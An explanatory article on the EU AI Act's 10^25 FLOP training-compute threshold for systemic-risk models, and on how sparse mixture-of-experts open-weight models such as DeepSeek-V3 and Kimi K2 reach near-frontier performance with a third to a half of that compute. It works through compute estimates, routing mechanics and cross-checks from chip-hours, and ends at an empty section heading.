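# Near-frontier open-weight models trained below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold

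## What is the 10^25 FLOP rule, and which models fall under it?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles cover AI systems, the finished products that people and companies use. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. These are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many different jobs and that other companies build into their own software. The Act places its heaviest model-related duties on developers of a subset of these, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short).

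Models fall into that class mainly because of the amount of computation used to train them. If training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities are on a par with those of the most advanced models, and it counts as a systemic-risk model unless its developer shows otherwise. Since late 2024, several models that anyone can download, most of them from Chinese companies, have come close to the best closed models of their time with training runs of roughly a third to a half of the 10^25 threshold.

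### Compute, training and open weights

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, and people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. A processor that managed 10^15 operations every second without a pause would need 10^10 seconds, about 317 years, to get through 10^25 of them. Ten thousand such processors would need about twelve days. (Real training runs take longer, since chips rarely work at full speed.)

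A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a short word or piece of a word). During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how far off its predictions were, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Each token takes some arithmetic for every parameter the model uses on it, so the total arithmetic, called training compute, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the compute needed per token.

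Regulators like training compute as a measure because it combines the size of the model and the size of its training data into one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The European Commission gives this reason in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but concedes in the same passage that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines are the main document on how the Commission interprets this part of the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

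Pre-training is the long first training run over a huge body of text, which gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is what the developer does afterwards to teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. The Act counts compute cumulatively, so the 10^25 figure covers more than the pre-training run.

Parameters are also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published them. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through an app or a paid interface.

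### How the Act sorts models

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

The definition of a general-purpose model doesn't include a compute threshold, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less compute than the threshold can be general-purpose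 if its abilities are unusually broad. These exceptions don't affect the models near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was trained with about thirty times the threshold compute.

The Act's duties also apply to providers based outside the EU. "Placing on the market" includes offering a model for direct download, free or paid, as long as it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A company in Hangzhou that posts its weights online can therefore be a provider under the Act.

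Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those recorded for the leading general-purpose AI models. This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to change over time, so a model that led the field in 2023 would not meet it if first released in 2026. The definition does not specify how close a model must come to "match" the leaders, or how many models count as leaders. The answers could determine whether a model a few months behind the best meets the definition.

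Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact comes either from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

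Article 51(1) then offers two routes into the class:

- **Route (a), capabilities.** The model has high-impact capabilities, which someone has to evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
- **Route (b), designation.** The Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in (a). It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts, and it must have regard to a list of criteria in Annex XIII.

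Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, the condition in route (a), if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not presume that a model below this threshold lacks those capabilities. If a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP matches the most advanced models, it meets the condition in route (a) on the plain wording, and the guidelines treat a model as classified from the moment it meets the condition in either route.

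In practice, route (a) has become almost entirely a compute test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* labels it the "compute threshold condition" and describes designation as the provision for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the threshold. The Commission also takes the view that a provider must notify it only when a model meets a requirement that triggers the presumption. Until the Commission adds benchmarks by a further legal act, that requirement is the compute threshold, apart from a parallel rule for companies that heavily modify someone else's systemic-risk model. A provider whose model rivals the best but falls below the threshold therefore has no duty to notify, which leaves the Commission without a filing to react to.

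Developers allocate their computing power before a big run begins, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they arrived at it. If it does not, they must keep tracking the total over the model's whole life.

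A provider that has notified the Commission can try to rebut the presumption. It must provide evidence showing that its model, exceptionally, lacks high-impact capabilities or carries no systemic risk for some other reason. Actual or forecast benchmark results are relevant, but the Commission does not accept the argument that a model falls outside the class because its developer has already mitigated the risks. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

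### What the classification changes

Article 53(1) places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current wording of these duties, along with an exemption for models under a free and open-source licence. Article 55 adds four more duties for providers of systemic-risk models.

| Duty | Open-source model outside the systemic-risk class | Other model outside the class | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
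|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
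| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave so that the provider can find and reduce the risks. Providers report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and where appropriate to national authorities. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by demonstrating another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

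A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. An open-weight model whose licence restricts what people may do with it is therefore treated like a closed one. The European Commission adds that the provider may not monetise the model.

Article 53(2) denies the open-source exemption to systemic-risk models, so crossing the threshold adds more duties for open developers than for closed ones. A closed provider takes on the four duties of Article 55. A non-European provider with a qualifying open licence takes on those four, the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative, going from two of the nine duties in the table to all nine.

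### A provisional figure

The legislators presented 10^25 as an "initial threshold", not a lasting measure of danger. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Under the recital, the threshold should change with technological and industrial developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement it. Any thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated risk. Decisions to designate individual models complement this system.

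Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

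Neither text settles whether the threshold should rise or fall. If better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, a threshold meant to catch that level should fall. But the bar for high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, so if the leading developers use more compute each year, a threshold meant to pick out only the leaders should rise.

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The EU amended the Act that month through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed how the Commission approves codes of practice, but it did not change the definitions, the classification rule or the duties of model providers.

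### When the rules apply

The chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing shows the penalties chapter starting the same day, but without the article on fines for model providers, and enforcement to follow on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 people when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

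Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers much of the first wave of efficient open-weight models, assuming they reached the EU market when their weights went online. DeepSeek-V3, its reasoning-focused successor R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 all came out between December 2024 and July 2025. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 don't get the extension.

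DeepSeek-V3 performed near the frontier when it was released, but was trained with about a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Act's compute-based presumption therefore does not apply to it, even though the Act defines the systemic-risk class by how a model's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models.

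## How does a mixture-of-experts model do more with less compute?

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Training compute depends on the number used per token, so the model could be very large while its training run stayed well below 10^25 FLOP. The benefit of the other 634 billion parameters is harder to determine, but it is far smaller than the 18-fold gain suggested by dividing 671 by 37.

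### From one block to many experts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks dozens of similar layers. Each token is represented as a long list of numbers (7,168 in DeepSeek-V3), which every layer revises in two steps. The attention step updates the list with information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately, multiplying its list by large grids of parameters, with a simple non-linear function in between, to produce a new list of the original length. In a dense model, both steps use all their parameters for every token.

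A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention step and breaks up the feed-forward step. Where a dense layer has one large feed-forward block, a mixture-of-experts layer has many small ones, called experts, plus a router, a small component that decides which experts each token will use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developer's own account of the model, describes 61 layers. The first three are dense, and each of the other 58 has 256 experts for the router to choose from and one more, the shared expert, that processes every token. In each of those 58 layers, a token goes through the following steps:

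1. The router compares the token's list of numbers with a reference list for each of the 256 experts and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do no work on this token.
3. Each of the eight processes the token separately.
4. The layer rescales the eight scores so that they sum to one, and uses them as weights to add up the eight results.
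5. The layer adds the shared expert's result and passes the total on.

In a simplified example, the router selects two of four experts. Suppose experts A, B, C and D score 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. The router picks A and C. Their scores sum to 1.5, so A's result gets a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and C's gets 0.4.

Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry or French. The router's parameters are learned along with all the others, and any division of labour between experts comes from training. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it.

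Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters are in its experts. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and 58 layers have 257 experts each, for a total of roughly 656 billion. A token passes through only nine experts in each of these layers, which adds up to 23 billion parameters across all 58. The other 14 billion or so that it uses are in the attention steps, the three dense layers and the tables that convert words to numbers and back.

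### Keeping the experts busy

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to be slightly better early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them, and so receives even more. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that the experts receiving few tokens get too little signal to learn from, while the popular ones become bottlenecks. A model in that state would store hundreds of billions of parameters that contribute little to its performance.

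The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the prediction error that training tries to reduce. In its common form, for n experts, the penalty is

n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where fᵢ is the share of token assignments that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Perfectly even routing gives a penalty of 1. If a router sent everything to one expert with full confidence, the penalty would be n. The developer multiplies the penalty by a coefficient that sets how strongly it counts.

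Training now has two aims, which can conflict. The best expert for a token may already be heavily used, and the penalty then pushes the router's parameters towards a worse choice. A strong penalty balances the experts well but makes the model weaker, while a weak one may not balance them at all.

DeepSeek addressed this by taking most of the balancing out of the loss. Each expert has an adjustable number, called its bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when selecting the top eight. After every training step, the bias goes down slightly for each expert that received more than its share of tokens and up slightly for each that received less. The bias affects only the selection, and the weights in step 4 still come from the original scores. In the toy example, suppose A has received so many tokens that its bias has fallen to −0.6. Its adjusted score is 0.3, below B's 0.4, so the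 token goes to C and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion and 300 billion tokens. The method produced better-performing models and better balance than the usual penalty. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* repeats the comparison on larger models and finds an improvement on most benchmarks. DeepSeek still kept a very small conventional penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text.

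### Counting the compute

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who counted the operations in a transformer one component at a time.

Training on a token begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. Each parameter multiplies one number, and the product is added to a running sum, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, and it needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's input, which is needed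 to continue to the layer below. That adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also counts the backward pass as taking twice as much compute as the forward pass.

Kaplan and colleagues were counting for dense models, where N is the size of the model, excluding its embedding tables. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router doesn't select for a token does no computation in the forward pass. Because that expert didn't contribute to the prediction, the backward pass does no computation for it either. N therefore has to be the number of active parameters.

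For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text, the formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the threshold in the AI Act.

The formula leaves out the part of the attention step that compares each token with earlier ones. The compute this takes depends on the length of the text, not on the number of parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a fuller count of about 250 billion operations per token for training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, where the formula gives 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the fuller count comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The formula is about 11% too low in this case, but both totals are well below the threshold.

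### Why the gain is not 18-fold

A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

six times the threshold and 18 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on software for training such models, gives the same 18:1 ratio between the parameters that DeepSeek-V3 stores and those it uses.

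But the dense model should perform much better, because it would apply all 671 billion parameters to every token. A fair comparison would use the compute a dense model would need to match DeepSeek-V3, and that dense model would have considerably fewer than 671 billion parameters.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 beat two dense models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on most benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 394 billion operations per token for a dense model of Qwen's size and 2,448 billion for one of Llama's. These are about 1.6 times and almost ten times as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3 used. They describe the saving as an order of magnitude, which is true only of the comparison with the larger model. The three models also differ in training data, date and methods, so it isn't possible to say how much of either ratio comes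 from the experts.

### What controlled experiments find

Researchers isolate the effect of the architecture by training dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same data. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, defines a model design's "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. (Loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better.) A leverage of 2 means the mixture-of-experts model needs half as much compute as the dense one.

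In one study, researchers trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the central experiment, they kept the arithmetic per token fixed and varied only the number of experts, from 2 to 256. At every compute budget they tried, more experts gave a lower loss, and the sparsest design, which used 0.8% of its experts on each token, had the lowest. Splitting experts into smaller ones helped up to a point and then began to hurt, and that point came sooner when the experts were poorly balanced. Other choices, such as the number of shared experts or of dense layers at the start, made little difference.

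The team then fitted a formula to these results and tested it on two models trained with far more compute. Ling-mini-beta is a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Its dense counterpart has 6.1 billion parameters. The team trained both models on the same trillion tokens, which took a seventh as much compute for Ling-mini-beta as for the dense model. They finished within about 0.01 of each other in loss, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the team's benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

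Ling-mini-beta stores about 20 times as many parameters as it uses, much like DeepSeek-V3, but its gain was only about sevenfold. The dense model that matched it on average had roughly a third as many total parameters, though the two differed widely on some tasks. Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, against the dense model's 48.0, but led by 16 points on a stricter version of the HumanEval coding test. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs varies widely by task.

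Other studies have measured both smaller and larger gains. Tian and colleagues cite an early DeepSeek model with 2.8 billion active parameters out of 16 billion that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of around 2.5. It used roughly an eighth of its experts on each token, so it was much less sparse. A 2024 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues reported gains of more than ten. Tian and colleagues usually found smaller gains than that, and they attribute the difference to that study's sparser models and its use of the same training settings for every model.

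DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if its experts cut the compute needed by more than a factor of about three, an equally good dense model built with the same data and methods would have crossed the EU's 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5% of its experts on each token (9 of 257, counting the shared one) and Ling-mini-beta uses 3.4%, so the sevenfold gain is a better guide than the 2.5-fold one. A sevenfold gain would put the dense equivalent at around 260 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a rough estimate, because DeepSeek-V3's training run was more than 600 times larger than Ling-mini-beta's and nobody has published a controlled comparison at that scale. However, the estimate would have to be far off for the dense model to fall under the threshold.

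Researchers disagree about whether the gain grows or shrinks in larger training runs. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models fades beyond a certain size, but Tian and colleagues found that it rises steadily with the compute budget. They argue that the earlier study trained all its models on a fixed amount of data, which left the mixture-of-experts models undertrained. Such models learn more slowly at first, and for a given budget they do best with less computation per token and more tokens than a dense model. This explanation is plausible and fits the long training runs of near-frontier models. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies theoretical conditions under which extra experts mainly improve results by a constant factor, without making performance rise any faster as compute increases.

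### How far developers can push sparsity

Moonshot AI tested how much compute greater sparsity would save before it built Kimi K2, which started from DeepSeek-V3's design. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), defines sparsity as the number of experts divided by the number active per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, so its sparsity is 32. In small-scale experiments with the number of active parameters held fixed, a model with a sparsity of 48 reached the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with a sparsity of 16, and 1.15 times less than one with a sparsity of 32.

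These ratios imply that doubling the number of experts from 8 to 16 times the active number cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, and doubling again to 32 cuts it by about the same factor. These gains are modest, and each doubling roughly doubles the parameters that the developer has to store. Moonshot tested ratios up to 64 but chose 48 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex.

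| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers (of which dense) | 61 (3) | 61 (1) |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 32 | 48 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |

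Kimi K2 is more than 50% larger than DeepSeek-V3 but does less arithmetic per token. Its successor, Kimi K3, is larger still and does more arithmetic per token than K2, although it is sparser. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses 16 of 896 routed experts per token, a sparsity of 56, and has 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Each token therefore takes about three times as much compute as in K2. A sparse design lowers the compute needed for a given quality, and developers can use the compute saved for a bigger model.

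Sparsity creates memory and communication demands that a FLOP count does not measure. All the experts have to sit in memory, including the ones that a given token skips. They are spread over many chips, so in every layer the system has to send tokens across the network to their experts and collect the results. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* concludes that communication limits the training of these models more than arithmetic does, unless the engineers organise the work around the problem. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that their leverage figures cover only theoretical FLOP. A sevenfold saving in compute is therefore likely to be a smaller saving in time and money, although the AI Act's threshold counts only the operations.

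### Efficiency from other sources

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also differ from older dense models in ways unrelated to experts. Some of these changes improve a model for the same training compute, while others make it cheaper to train or run.

DeepSeek's attention design, multi-head latent attention, greatly reduces the cost of serving long conversations but has little effect on the training total. When a model answers a question, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Latent attention compresses that data. Zhao and colleagues put it at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2 uses the same method with half as many attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with each other. Moonshot found that doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the compute needed to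 run the model on texts of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

Multi-token prediction lets a model learn more from the same text. An ordinary model learns to predict the next token at each position, while DeepSeek-V3 has an extra module that also predicts the token after that. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, models trained this way did better on most benchmarks than otherwise identical ones. The module adds 14 billion stored parameters and a little arithmetic during training. Users can discard it afterwards or use it to generate text faster.

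Developers can also gain from a better optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Most have long used AdamW. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a newer optimiser, Muon, after finding in earlier work that it gave substantially better models for the same compute, model size and data. Muon proved unstable in larger runs. In a test model with 9 billion active parameters, some scores in the attention step climbed past 1,000, a level that often disrupts training. Moonshot added a correction that shrinks the responsible parameters whenever a score goes above 100. Kimi K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

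Better data can improve a model without adding training tokens. Good text is scarce, and a model learns less each time the same text is repeated. Moonshot had a language model rewrite passages in different styles and checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. It then tested an early version of Kimi K2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training on the original text ten times gave 23.8% correct answers, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Both methods used ten passes, so training K2 should have taken about the same compute, though the rewriting took extra. For the final training run, Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice.

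Developers rarely report these effects separately for a finished model. Moonshot puts Kimi K3's overall efficiency gain over K2 at about 2.5 times, which combines the effects of new attention methods, greater sparsity, and better training and data. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* points out that most controlled studies hold the attention and dense layers fixed, so they measure what the experts contribute when nothing else changes. Multiplying the separate gains would assume that they don't overlap, which nobody has shown.

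Low-precision arithmetic also makes training faster and cheaper, but unlike a mixture-of-experts design, it does not reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek-V3's training used FP8 for most of its heavy multiplication. This format stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed of a calculation and halves the memory the numbers take up. In DeepSeek's trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. But multiplying two 8-bit numbers is still one floating-point operation, and the definition in Article 3(67) of the AI Act does not distinguish by precision, so FP8 did not lower DeepSeek-V3's total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If anything, low precision could raise a model's total, since a developer with a fixed budget can afford more operations.

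## How much training compute did these models use?

The formula that gave 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 works for any model whose developer discloses the number of active parameters and training tokens. Chinese open-weight developers often disclose both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't for their leading models, so outsiders know much less about those training runs.

The table covers pre-training only.

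| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (dense) | September 2024 | 72.7 billion | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
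| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

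The inputs come from the developers' technical reports, including *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). GLM-4.5 is from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI training runs, arrives at the same totals for the two dense models.

The four mixture-of-experts models from 2024 and 2025 used between 30% and 48% of the threshold. All four used less compute than Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model with far fewer total parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B has the fewest active parameters of the four but used the most compute, because Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text as DeepSeek or Moonshot used for theirs. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the fourfold difference in their compute comes from their active parameter counts.

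Moonshot later trained Kimi K2.5 by continuing K2's pre-training on about 15 trillion more tokens, this time a mixture of text and images, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The number of active parameters stayed the same, so the formula gives another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the combined total to roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60% of the threshold.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, close enough that rounding in the parameter and token counts matters. If it has between 48.5 and 49.5 billion active parameters and was trained on between 32.5 and 33.5 trillion tokens, the total is between 9.5 × 10^24 and just under 10^25 FLOP. The model therefore stays below the threshold on this count, but a small amount of compute that the formula leaves out could put it over.

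### How far the inputs can be trusted

Open weights let anyone check the parameter counts. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page lists the settings in the model's published configuration file: 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has three 7,168 by 3,072 matrices, or about 66 million parameters. Across all 61 layers, the experts total 1.55 trillion parameters, close to the 1.6 trillion DeepSeek reports. Each token passes through six routed experts and the shared one in every layer, using 28 billion of the model's 49 billion active parameters. Most of the rest are in the attention steps.

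The token count leaves no comparable trace in the files. Only the developer knows how much text went through the model, and a developer that wanted to appear below a threshold could understate it. A second way of estimating compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of running time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak speed that the chips reach in practice. DeepSeek's report on V3 puts pre-training at 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, counting each chip's hours separately. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives that speed as about 990 trillion operations per second. At full speed throughout, the chips would have performed

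(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

The formula's total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies a utilisation of 35%, and the fuller count of 3.7 × 10^24, which includes all of the attention step, implies 39%. Both are ordinary values, given that Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. The token count and the chip-hours are therefore consistent with each other. DeepSeek reported both, however, so this check is more likely to catch a mistake than deliberate misreporting.

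The hardware figure also gives an upper limit. At 16-bit speed, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training could not have reached 10^25 operations even if the chips had run at their peak the whole time. The 8-bit format that DeepSeek mostly used raises the limit to 1.9 × 10^25. To reach 10^25, DeepSeek would have needed to sustain more than half of the peak 8-bit speed, which is three times the speed that its token count implies.

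The same method works for a planned training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model, unrelated to Kimi K2, with 688 billion parameters, about the size of DeepSeek-V3, and 33 billion active. The developers based their compute budget on about 70 days with 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. That allows 7.0 × 10^24 operations at full speed, and 2.4 to 2.8 × 10^24 at a utilisation of 35% to 40%, which is about a quarter of the threshold. By the formula, this is enough to train the model on about 12 to 14 trillion tokens.

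### The "Flash" models

Several developers now release a smaller, cheaper, faster model alongside their flagship, usually with "Flash" in the name. These models are much further below the threshold than the flagships. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took a quarter less pre-training compute than DeepSeek-V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the base model of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on 17 of 24 benchmarks.

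For some of the others, the token count is unknown or unconfirmed, but that hardly affects the answer. Running the formula backwards gives the number of tokens at which pre-training alone would reach 10^25 FLOP:

break-even tokens = 10^25 ÷ (6 × active parameters)

| Model | Active parameters | Break-even tokens |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23 billion | 72 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 93 trillion |
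| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 98 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 6 billion | 278 trillion |

The largest token count in the first table is 36 trillion. The first of these models would need twice that to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the last would need eight times that. The figures for GLM-5.3-Flash are less reliable than the others because they come from a machine-written news analysis, *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026). But even with twice as many active parameters, the model would still need 46 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

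Some of the models in this table are large and capable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models, also separate from Moonshot's, and ranks the 375-billion-parameter version first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tool use. Such a model would have to be trained on an extremely large amount of text for the compute presumption to apply to it.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shows why total parameter count is a poor guide to compute. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists it at 180 billion parameters. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) counts 125 billion in the main model and 51 billion in a table of stored entries for short sequences of tokens. The model looks up entries in this table instead of multiplying by all of it, so the table takes up memory but adds very little arithmetic.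 Most of the computation for each token uses only 6 billion parameters.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

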